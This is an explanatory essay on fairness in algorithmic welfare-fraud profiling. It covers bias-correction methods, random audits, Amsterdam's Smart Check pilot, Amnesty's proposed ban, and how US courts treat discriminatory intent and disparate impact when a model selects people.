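The weakness of this rule is that people can think of a plausible explanation for almost any variable, and even a correct explanation doesn't prevent a disparity. According to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), distance from the parents' home helped predict misuse of the Dutch student grant, but Algorithm Audit still judged the variable inappropriate because it was strongly linked to migration background.

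### Reweighting past cases

Reweighting keeps the variables but changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a city has 1,000 past cases, and officials labelled 260 of 400 migrants and 240 of 600 other people as worth investigating. A common formula gives each case in group $g$ with label $y$ the weight

$$w_{gy} = \frac{n_g \times n_y}{n \times n_{gy}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of cases, $n_g$ the number in the group, $n_y$ the number with the label, and $n_{gy}$ the number with both. This is the number of cases one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

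| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, worth investigating | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Migrants, not worth investigating | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |
| Others, worth investigating | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Others, not worth investigating | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so a variable that only indicates migration no longer helps predict the label. The city needs to know the migration status of people in past cases, but not of new applicants.

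This method treats the whole difference in the records as an artefact. If migrants really do make more errors, perhaps because the forms are hard to understand in a second language, the reweighted model will underestimate their risk. The weights also balance only past cases, so the gap can return if new applicants differ from old ones.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, so it can produce a model that is very inaccurate for a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, instead looks for the model whose worst group does best:

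$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\ell$ measures its error on a case with facts $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$. The software needs a group label for each training case.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared Group DRO with four other correction methods on image data. They deliberately made the test hard by using few images and very strong spurious correlations. The most consistently effective method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds slightly altered images to the training data to break the model's reliance on a misleading feature. It was the only one of the five that did not need group labels. People rarely have such labels, and a tool for finding the groups automatically struggled when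 they were very small. The test images also included too few minority cases for the researchers to tune the methods reliably. An agency with 50 files from one community would have the same problem.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a simpler method that needs no group labels, and tests it on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a model must tell land birds from water birds. Most land birds in the training images appear against land and most water birds against water, so the model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 images break this pattern.

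Kumar first trained a model normally, then blurred every training image and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The idea is that a model has to memorise the images that don't fit its shortcut, and memorised answers are fragile. Blurring changed the answer for about 70 percent of those images, compared with 7.3 percent of land birds on land and 3.5 percent of water birds on water. Kumar then retrained the model so that, for each kind of bird, images with fragile answers and images with stable answers counted equally.

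| Training method | Accuracy, all test images | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Groups guessed by blurring | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| True group labels | 92.3% | 85.8% |

The method achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that true labels gave. But Kumar tested it on one dataset, trained each model once, and did not compare it with rival methods.

The experiment shows that engineers can make a model rely less on a shortcut without naming the groups, if some training examples contradict the shortcut. This is harder to do with benefit claims. Every Waterbirds image has a correct label, so higher accuracy for a group means the model recognises the birds in that group better. In a benefit agency's files, the label may reflect whom officials chose to check, so higher accuracy could mean the model copies their choices more closely. Blurring also has no obvious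 equivalent for a file with 15 facts about a person. And the claimants who are hard for a model to classify may not belong to the group that faces extra checks.

### Separate thresholds

An agency can also keep the model unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. Suppose two groups have 10,000 claimants each and the agency knows everyone's true risk. Group A has 200 people with a 30 percent risk of fraud and 800 with a 10 percent risk. Group B has 400 people with a 30 percent risk and 1,600 with a 10 percent risk. Everyone else has a 1 percent risk, and the agency can make 600 checks.

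| | Checks in A / B | Frauds found | Honest people checked in A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 200 / 400 | 180 | 140 / 280 |
| Equal number of checks in each group | 300 / 300 | 160 | 230 / 210 |

Separate thresholds nearly equalise the number of honest people checked, but the agency finds 20 fewer frauds. It also checks 100 people in group A with a 10 percent risk while not checking 100 people in group B with a 30 percent risk. If group B's scores were higher because of excessive checks in the past, rather than real differences in risk, separate thresholds could instead lead the agency to treat people with equal risk more alike.

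To apply these thresholds, the agency must know every new claimant's group, and the law may not let it use that information.

### Random audits

Those remedies all use the recorded outcomes as they are. A random audit replaces selective labels with results from people selected at random. An agency can use these results to train a model or test an existing one.

The agency does not have to check everyone at the same rate, as long as it draws people by lot and records their chances of selection. It can then count each checked person as $1/\pi$ people, where $\pi$ is that person's chance of being drawn. In the earlier example with two equally honest groups, officials checked 2 percent of group A and found 10 frauds, and checked 10 percent of group B and found 50. The correction gives

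$$\frac{10}{0.02} = 500 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{50}{0.10} = 500$$

which are the true totals. The method fails if some people have no chance of being checked, as is the case when an agency investigates only the highest scores.

Random audits need a lot of checks when fraud is rare. Suppose 2 percent of one group and 4 percent of another commit fraud. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, the agency needs about

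$$n = 7.8 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{(0.04-0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}130$$

checks in each group. If the smaller group makes up 5 percent of claimants, a simple lottery would have to include about 23,000 people to reach that number. The agency could draw extra people from the smaller group, but those people would then face more checks than everyone else, which is the burden the audit was meant to measure.

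### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an *MIT Technology Review* article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

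Engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can indicate ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets people trace its scores back to individual variables.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, did not. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment. It wrote that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

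The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the first version of the model, and which group fared worse depended on the measure.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
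| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Amsterdam chose the measure in the top row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But if the model had wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group, honest applicants would not have had equal chances of being flagged. The figures imply that about 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have had a 37 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 28 percent for an honest Dutch applicant.

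The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Engineers then reweighted the training data for these two groups, changing the weights in the same directions as in the invented example. The table shows which group caseworkers and each version of the model wrongly flagged more often.

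| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tested on past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the test on past applications, reweighting almost closed the gap between nationalities on the city's chosen measure. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked the results for parents.

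Before the pilot, the city said in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said the model was better than staff at deciding which applications to investigate. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists both advantages but marks the system as out of use.

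In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The gaps by nationality and sex also reversed.

It is unclear how directly the city compared the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison was with earlier applicants, who may have been different.

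The model flagged too many applicants, probably because its threshold was too low for a population in which cases worth investigating were far rarer than in the training data. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged about 10 percent of them, a 22 percent gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The city would have needed a longer pilot to find out whether the bias had really reversed.

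The project team wanted another 12 months, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam had good reason to stop using the model, which had failed in its main purpose of reducing investigations. The evidence of bias was a weaker reason, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

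### Amnesty's case for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. The ban would cover handwritten rules like DUO's as well as trained models, even when a person makes the final decision. In its statement *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, Amnesty also said authorities should stop the development, production and sale of such systems. The statement accompanied a report that draws on 133 academic publications and human rights law.

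Amnesty International argues that prediction without a theory is unsound. Developers let software search for correlations and do not explain why a characteristic should lead to fraud. Without a tested explanation, Amnesty argues, nobody can know when the pattern will stop holding, and an official who investigates someone because of a score treats the correlation as a cause. It concludes that a correlation should count as spurious until someone shows otherwise, and that a simple correlation is not meaningful evidence of how likely a person is to commit fraud.

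That last claim goes too far. A correlation that comes from a common cause, like the earlier one between moving house and reporting errors, still changes the probability of finding an error, and a random audit could measure by how much. Amnesty International is right that such a pattern can fail without warning when circumstances change, and that a useful correlation isn't necessarily enough reason to search someone's home.

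Amnesty International also cites a scientific contest in which hundreds of researchers used 15 years of data to try to predict six outcomes in families' lives, such as eviction. None of their models was accurate, according to the results published in 2020. This is good evidence against confident forecasts about individuals, but weaker evidence against benefit checks, where the error or fraud has usually already happened and the agency only needs to rank cases better than chance. Still, Amnesty International knows of no published evaluation of a welfare fraud system that reports high predictive performance.

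Amnesty International objects that agencies mistake random samples for the truth. Random audits cannot show that a model is fair, because a random draw removes the bias in who gets checked but not the bias in what counts as a violation or how officials judge it. If officials distrust foreign documents, they will record more errors among migrants in a random sample too. Many agencies also record honest mistakes and deliberate fraud under one label.

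Random samples can still rule out some explanations. In Sweden, for example, a random sample showed that a higher rate of mistakes could not explain why the model selected more women. Algorithm Audit recommends testing profiling criteria on random samples. It told Amnesty International that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk. Amnesty International replies that the standard does not define this relationship or require anyone to exclude other explanations.

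Finally, Amnesty International argues that statistics can raise a suspicion of discrimination but cannot prove its absence, because some form of bias will always escape the test. The arithmetic supports this. For each of five yes-or-no characteristics, an auditor can select people who have it, people who lack it, or both, which makes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ groups besides the whole population. If each group is tested at the 5 percent level, about 12 will show a "significant" gap by chance. Real gaps in the smallest groups will go unnoticed, since the 1,600 applications in Amsterdam's pilot would leave an average of 50 for each full combination of the five characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing.

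A requirement to prove that no bias exists anywhere would rule out caseworkers as well as models. But an audit can estimate a likely upper bound on the gap for a particular group, and an agency could publish that bound.

### Would people choose better?

Defenders of models point out that someone has to choose whom to check. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, because an investigator can examine how they work and test them with different inputs. If an investigator asked a caseworker to judge the same file again as if the applicant were a man, the answer would not be reliable. Amsterdam's executive wrote in October 2023 that algorithms could also help officials give more uniform reasons for decisions, while acknowledging that they could be biased (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

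The two Dutch cases where investigators could measure human bias provide strong evidence of it. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. DUO's risk scores already contained a disparity, and its staff added another large one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the Pulitzer Center's reporters, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping the pilot was a decision to return to a biased process.

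The argument that models can be inspected is weaker in practice, because outsiders can test a model only if they have access to it. Amsterdam shared its model willingly, but Rotterdam did so only after a long delay, and Sweden never did. An agency that keeps its model secret gives up much of the advantage that defenders claim for it. A model can also repeat a single mistake in every case, while caseworkers' mistakes vary from person to person.

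Comparing models with caseworkers also doesn't settle whether either should choose whom to check. The DWP defends its advances model partly by saying that checking everyone would burden all honest claimants. Until 2007, for example, Amsterdam made a home visit to every welfare applicant. But an agency that can't check everyone could draw names by lot instead of having a model or a caseworker choose.

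### Choosing by lot

Amnesty International recommends random selection as an alternative to risk profiling. In May 2026 a Dutch state committee on discrimination and racism did the same, and said there was little convincing evidence that profiling is more effective.

DUO's student grant checks provide some evidence on that point. Its risk-based checks found misuse in 28 to 39 percent of cases, and its random checks in 3.6 to 3.8 percent. For every 1,000 checks, that gives:

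| Selection method | Cases of misuse found | Students checked without result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile and staff | 280–390 | 610–720 |
| Lot | 36–38 | 962–964 |

Amnesty International calls a system that is wrong more than six times out of ten a severe operational failure. By that standard, a random selection that finds nothing 96 times out of 100 is worse. Amnesty International is wrong to say that almost any targeted selection is guaranteed to beat a random one when fraud is rare. Checking only people born in March, for example, should find fraud at about the same rate as random checks.

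The advantage of DUO's method may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the result reflects the staff's choices as well as the risk scores. Inspectors may also have searched harder when they already suspected a student, and the standard of proof was low. Even so, the effect of these factors would have to be very large to explain a seven- to elevenfold difference.

A lottery does guarantee an equal chance of selection, so honest people in every group face the same probability of a check. That was far from true under DUO's old system. A lottery also reaches people who have learned to avoid a profile's warning signs, and it produces the random sample an agency needs to measure fraud.

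Even when people are selected at random, inspectors can still question one group more closely or accept fewer of its explanations, so an agency would have to compare the results and length of checks between groups.

The choice depends largely on what a check involves and how much harm undetected cases do. A lottery is easier to justify when each check takes a few minutes and the agency can do many. DUO would need roughly 7,400 to 10,800 random home visits to find as much misuse as it found in 1,000 targeted ones, and nearly all the students visited would have done nothing wrong. An agency that cannot justify so many visits could accept finding less misuse, or replace most visits with less intrusive checks.

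DUO could also divide its checks between the two methods. If it had made 800 of every 1,000 checks by its old method, with a hit rate of 30 percent, and 200 at random, it would have found about 247 cases of misuse instead of 300. The random checks would have found only about seven of those, so DUO would have had to combine several years of results before it could compare groups. In the meantime, the other 800 checks would still have fallen more heavily on some groups than on others.

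## Why is discriminatory intent hard to prove when a model selects people?

In the United States, a person who believes that a public agency's model singles out their group can sue under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds states and cities, or under the Fifth Amendment, which places a similar duty on the federal government. Unless the agency openly classifies people by a trait such as race, the claimant must prove that officials meant to treat the group differently. Some statutes require proof only of the effect, but under the Constitution a gap in referral rates is rarely enough, and a model can produce one without anyone intending it.

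### Impact, purpose and "because of"

The rule comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that an official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact". Two Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force had challenged a written test of verbal skills, called Test 21, which Black candidates failed about four times as often as white ones. An appeals court ruled for them because of that gap and because the police had not shown that the test predicted job performance. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that if unequal impact were enough, courts might have to strike down a wide range of tax, welfare and licensing rules that burden poor people more than rich ones.

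A judge may still infer intent from all the facts together, including impact. Occasionally the pattern is so extreme that only race can explain it. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting all but one of about 80 applications from other people. The gaps found in model audits are much smaller, such as the roughly twofold gap for non-UK nationals in Britain's Universal Credit advances model.

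In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what other evidence can show discriminatory purpose. A developer wanted to build 190 homes for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where only 27 of 64,000 residents were Black, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Court said that a claimant has to prove only that race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, not that it was the sole or main reason. The left column of the table lists the kinds of evidence the Court identified, and the right column lists possible equivalents when an agency uses a model.

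| Evidence of purpose | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| How heavily the decision falls on one group | Referral rates by group |
| The history behind the decision | Earlier models or campaigns that targeted the group |
| The sequence of events before the decision | Dates on which staff changed a variable, target or threshold |
| Departures from normal procedure | A fairness test or legal review that staff skipped |
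| Departures from the usual criteria | A choice of one model when another was more accurate |
| What officials said or wrote at the time | Emails, minutes, design documents, instructions to a vendor |

The developer lost. The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, had followed its usual procedure, and had applied its policy on apartments fairly consistently. The trial judge had let the developer's lawyers ask board members what information they had when they voted, but not why they voted that way. The Supreme Court accepted this and said that officials should have to testify about their motives only in extraordinary cases. Even if the developer had proved that race played a part, the village could have won by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

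Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney*. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute priority for many state jobs. Fewer than 2 percent of the state's veterans were women, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney 442 U.S. 256 (1979)*. A lower court found the harm to women's job prospects too inevitable to be unintended. The Supreme Court accepted that legislators could foresee the harm, but ruled that foresight was not a discriminatory purpose. For that, legislators had to have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

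### Strong statistics and missing documents

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death by a Georgia jury for killing a white police officer challenged his sentence using a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After allowing for 39 other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him, 5 to 4, because the study did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his own case. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains the Court's objection that if the statistics proved discrimination in his case, they would also prove it in every capital case in Georgia with a Black defendant and a white victim.

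The Court also stressed that a different jury had decided each case on its own facts. This reasoning applies less well to a model, because the same weights produce everyone's score. If those weights penalise a group, they also penalise the claimant as a member of it, and an expert with access to the model can measure by how much. This evidence would overcome part of the problem in *McCleskey*, but it would not show why officials adopted the model. The whole problem remains if staff choose among the people the model flags, as they did with Dutch student grants.

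*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) concerned access to documents that might prove intent. Black defendants facing federal crack-cocaine charges in California asked for prosecutors' records. They pointed out that in all 24 such cases the local public defender's office had closed in 1991, the defendant was Black. The Supreme Court refused the request because this did not show that prosecutors had passed over similar people of other races.

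Like the lawyers' figures on Dutch students with a migration background, a list of the people a model referred would not show how many similar people the agency left alone. Only the agency knows that number. A claimant may therefore need the agency's records to persuade a court to order their release.

*Armstrong* is about prosecutors, whose decisions American courts are especially reluctant to question. Several federal appeals courts have since required less evidence from defendants who challenge how investigators picked their targets. When a benefit claimant brings a civil suit, *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) applies instead. The complaint must contain facts that make deliberate discrimination plausible, or a judge can dismiss the case before the claimant sees any documents.

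### Whose purpose counts

A trained model has no purpose for a court to examine. A weight that harms a group is there because it improved the fit to past cases. A court therefore has to look at the people who built and used the model. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the "screener", the algorithm that scores each person, from the "trainer", the algorithm that produces the screener from past cases. People decide which outcome the trainer predicts, which variables it can use and which past cases it learns from. The trainer then sets the weights more or less mechanically.

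The people who made those decisions may not know what the model learned. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. An engineer whose model relies on an unnoticed proxy could truthfully testify that they didn't want or expect a gap between groups. In *Feeney*, the Court found no discriminatory purpose even though legislators did expect a gap.

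Responsibility may also be divided. Suppose a vendor trains a model, a state agency buys it because it finds a lot of fraud, and an official checks the files the model flags. The vendor's engineers know the variables but did not decide to use the model on these claimants. The agency's managers decided that but may never have seen the weights. The official may not know that a model chose the files. Each can say that someone else was responsible for the gap between groups, and it is unclear when a court would treat a vendor's purpose as the agency's own. Kim (2017) writes in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that traditional anti-discrimination law is poorly suited to this kind of harm because it tends to look for a specific "bad actor".

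Finally, the agency can say that it chose the model because the model works. In *Washington v. Davis*, Test 21 predicted how well recruits would do in police training, which counted against an inference of discrimination. The city did not have to show that the test predicted good police work. An agency could similarly defend a fraud model by showing that it predicts what officials recorded, even if the records are a poor guide to who committed fraud. Kim argues that, in employment law, it is circular to justify a model by its correlation with job performance when the software built the model by searching for such correlations. Kim thinks it is more important to ask what the correlation means.

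Accuracy is a much weaker defence if the government uses a protected characteristic directly. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited figures showing that police had arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women. The Supreme Court ruled that this connection was too weak to justify using sex as a proxy for drunk driving. A fraud model with a good hit rate could rely on a similar pattern, in which a group has a higher rate of fraud but nearly all its members are honest.

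The law is less clear if a model reaches the same result through other variables. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that favours men because women at the firm have tended to leave sooner. They write that this can be disparate treatment even if the model has no data on sex, but that using a proxy is more obviously relevant to a claim of disparate impact, which needs no proof of intent.

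### Bias by accident and bias in disguise

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law how a hiring model can discriminate without anyone intending it. Several of the causes they gave were described earlier: the choice of what to predict, past decisions that reflect prejudice, and variables closely linked to a group. They added that the data may not be detailed enough to judge everyone equally well. For example, an employer who relies on the reputation of an applicant's college will overlook skilled people from colleges with weaker reputations, and such people may be more common in some groups.

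The distance between home and work can be a proxy for race. A company called Evolv found that this distance was one of the best predictors of how soon employees would leave, but removed it from its model because American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race. Other companies kept using it. An employer that kept it for its accuracy would have a neutral reason, and a claimant would find it difficult to prove a discriminatory one.

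In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) call this kind of discrimination an "unintentional emergent property" of an algorithm's use. They warn that its source can be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court.

The same process can hide deliberate discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. An employer who wants to exclude a group could search the data for a reliable but non-obvious proxy for membership in it, then use that proxy as if it were an ordinary predictor. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a slower method, in which a firm could deliberately hire the least productive minority applicants for a few years, then train a model on the results. The model would predict that minority workers perform badly, and it would look accurate when the firm tested it on company records.

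In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst considered masking, the use of a model to hide deliberate discrimination, less worrying than accidental bias. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complex and costly disguise. This argument is less convincing for an organisation that already has a model, since adding one more variable may cost almost nothing. Kim notes that masking poses no conceptual problem for the law, because hidden intent is still intent, but says it may be hard to prove in practice.

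### The evidence a model leaves behind

Kleinberg and colleagues' case for models, mentioned earlier, starts from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. A manager who prefers white applicants may lie about it or may not be aware of it. In one experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. This was strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it could not prove that any particular employer had discriminated in a particular decision.

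Reporters tested Rotterdam's model by changing one characteristic at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other tests that investigators could run if they had access to a model. An outside expert could train a new model with the same data and target. If the new model is much more accurate, the original engineers may have done poor work or hidden something in the code. The expert could also run the training software on artificial data in which minority applicants are the better workers. If the resulting model still strongly favours white applicants, something other than the data is probably responsible.

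The choice of what a model predicts can also be evidence of intent. Suppose a firm says it built its model to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most in its workers. If the firm has shown little interest in punctuality in many years of performance reviews and promotions, Kleinberg and colleagues would treat the contradiction as a "smoking gun". A court could also ask why the US tax agency's model for low-income claimants targeted overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax, since that choice determined which racial group faced more audits. The agency would have a neutral answer, because audits of overclaimed credits are much cheaper.

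These tests can miss bias in the training data. If a firm has filled its records with badly chosen minority workers, an expert who trains a new model on those records will get the same biased result. To find the problem, the expert would have to compare the training data with the wider pool of past applicants. The tests also show what a model does more clearly than why people built it that way. A claimant might use them to prove that a proxy caused the referral, but would still have to show that someone chose the proxy because of its effect on the group.

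The argument also depends on conditions that agencies often do not meet. Kleinberg and colleagues say that an organisation must store the training data, the algorithms and the target, and let investigators examine and experiment with them. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without such rules. Some systems retrain so often that nobody keeps the version that made a given decision. Vendors also resist disclosure because secrecy protects the value of their product. Kleinberg and colleagues want legislators or regulators to require these records, since requiring them would be an unusual and aggressive step for a court. The Danish and Swedish investigations show why such a requirement may be necessary.

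### Nationality in the open

Suppose a US state's benefit agency uses the invented model described earlier, in which each recent move adds 1.2 to a claimant's sum and irregular earnings add 0.8. The agency refers everyone with a risk score above 0.10. It then adds nationality as a variable, as the Dutch tax authority did for childcare benefits, and training gives non-citizens another 0.9. A citizen with one move and irregular earnings scores 0.07, and a non-citizen with the same record scores 0.15, so the agency refers only the non-citizen.

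This claimant does not have to prove a hidden purpose. Weinzweig (1983), in *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause*, explains that a claimant in a race case must prove purpose when the government has not used an explicit racial category. The same logic should apply to nationality, which is an explicit category here. The agency could argue that software set the weight of 0.9, but the agency's staff supplied the variable and acted on the score.

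The dispute would then be about whether the agency had a good enough reason. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down state rules that denied welfare to non-citizens, applying the strict standard it uses for race. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), it gave the federal government much more freedom to treat non-citizens differently. A state agency would therefore probably find it harder to justify the extra checks than a federal one. But both cases were about who could receive a benefit, so a court would still have to decide how far they apply to extra checks on people who are entitled to it.

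### A proxy and a memo

Suppose the agency's lawyers tell it to remove nationality from the model. An official writes a memo saying that money transfers abroad would pick out the same people. A week later, staff add transfers and skip the usual fairness test. Training gives this variable a weight of 0.9.

This is masking, and *Arlington Heights* gives a court several grounds for finding discriminatory intent. The memo records what an official wanted, and staff added the variable within days, departing from normal procedure. A court could readily infer that the agency chose the variable because of its effect on non-citizens. But a claimant would have difficulty finding out that the memo exists. The agency may argue that it is a confidential legal communication, and without the memo, the files show only that staff added a variable that improved the model's fit.

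The agency could also argue that it would have added transfers anyway, since they can be a sign of undeclared income. If the claimant has proved a discriminatory purpose, the agency has to prove this. Recalculating the scores gives part of the answer:

| Claimant with irregular earnings and transfers abroad | Score with transfers in the model | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| One recent move | 0.15 | 0.07 |
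| Two recent moves | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The agency would have referred the claimant with two moves in either case. The claimant with one move seems to have been referred because of the new variable. But if engineers retrained the model without transfers, other variables would probably take over some of the weight, and this claimant might still score above 0.10. *Arlington Heights* concerned one vote on one plot of land and gives no guidance on which comparison a court should use.

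Much also depends on the wording of the memo. If the official had written that transfers would reveal more fraud but would unfortunately affect mostly non-citizens, the agency would have acted "in spite of" the effect, and the claimant would probably lose. The case is harder if the official wrote that non-citizens commit more fraud and that transfers are a good way to identify non-citizens. The official may feel no hostility and may even be right about the rates of fraud, but they chose the variable because it picks out the group, which seems closer to "because of". The agency would reply that it wanted to find fraud and that selecting the group was only a means of doing so.

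### A model that stays in use after an audit

Finally, suppose there was no memo and the agency had an ordinary reason for including transfers. Auditors then find that the model refers non-citizens 2.3 times as often as citizens, and the director keeps using it.

Under *Feeney*, knowing about the gap does not by itself prove an intent to cause it. But the Court defined purpose to include a course of action that a decision-maker "selected or reaffirmed", so a judge could examine why the director kept the model as well as why the agency first adopted it. The Court also said that a judge can draw a strong inference that officials wanted a harmful effect when that effect is inevitable. The inference failed in *Feeney* because the harm to women was an unavoidable result of a legitimate policy of rewarding veterans, and the other evidence indicated no intent to discriminate.

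Judges have disagreed about how much weight to give foreseeable harm. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in *Washington v. Davis* that people are normally presumed to intend the natural consequences of their actions. In *Feeney*, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that when a rule's effect on women is inevitable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part. The majority did not require this, but within weeks the Court accepted foreseeable effects as evidence of intent in a school segregation case.

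How strongly the agency's case suggests discriminatory intent would depend on what else the auditors found. If checks confirmed fraud in 30 percent of referrals in both groups, the director could plausibly say that the agency kept the model because it found fraud. Suppose instead that the hit rate was 15 percent for non-citizens and 30 percent for citizens, and that engineers had offered a replacement that found just as much fraud with a smaller gap and at no extra cost. The aim of finding fraud would then no longer explain the director's choice to keep the old model. A court could treat that choice as a departure from the agency's usual criteria, although the director might just have been careless or slow.

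A federal judge found intentional discrimination on partly similar evidence in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013). New York's police had made about 4.4 million street stops in eight and a half years, and about 88 percent led to no arrest or summons. Officers found weapons in 1.0 percent of stops of Black people and 1.4 percent of stops of white people. The city argued that its stops reflected the race of suspects in crime reports. The judge replied that most of the people stopped were innocent, so there was no reason to expect their racial makeup to match that of the suspects. But the judge also had testimony about orders to stop "the right people", and evidence that senior officials had ignored warnings for years. The city later dropped its appeal, so no higher court ruled on this reasoning.

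An audit can therefore help a claimant, which gives agencies a reason not to do one. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) reports that fear of liability has discouraged people who build algorithms from measuring or reducing bias, because doing so would mean using data on protected characteristics. If an agency never measures the gap, its director can truthfully say that nobody knew about it, and a claimant may have no figures to put in a complaint.

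## Which laws apply without proof of intent?

A person who cannot prove what officials intended may still challenge a model's effect. This is called a disparate impact claim in the United States and an indirect discrimination claim in Europe. American disparate impact law mainly protects workers, tenants and borrowers, and since 2025 several federal departments have abolished the rules that extended it to programmes they fund. European law covers benefits more directly, but claimants need evidence that often only the agency has.

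### The three steps of an American claim

The company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, was aimed at consequences as well as motives.

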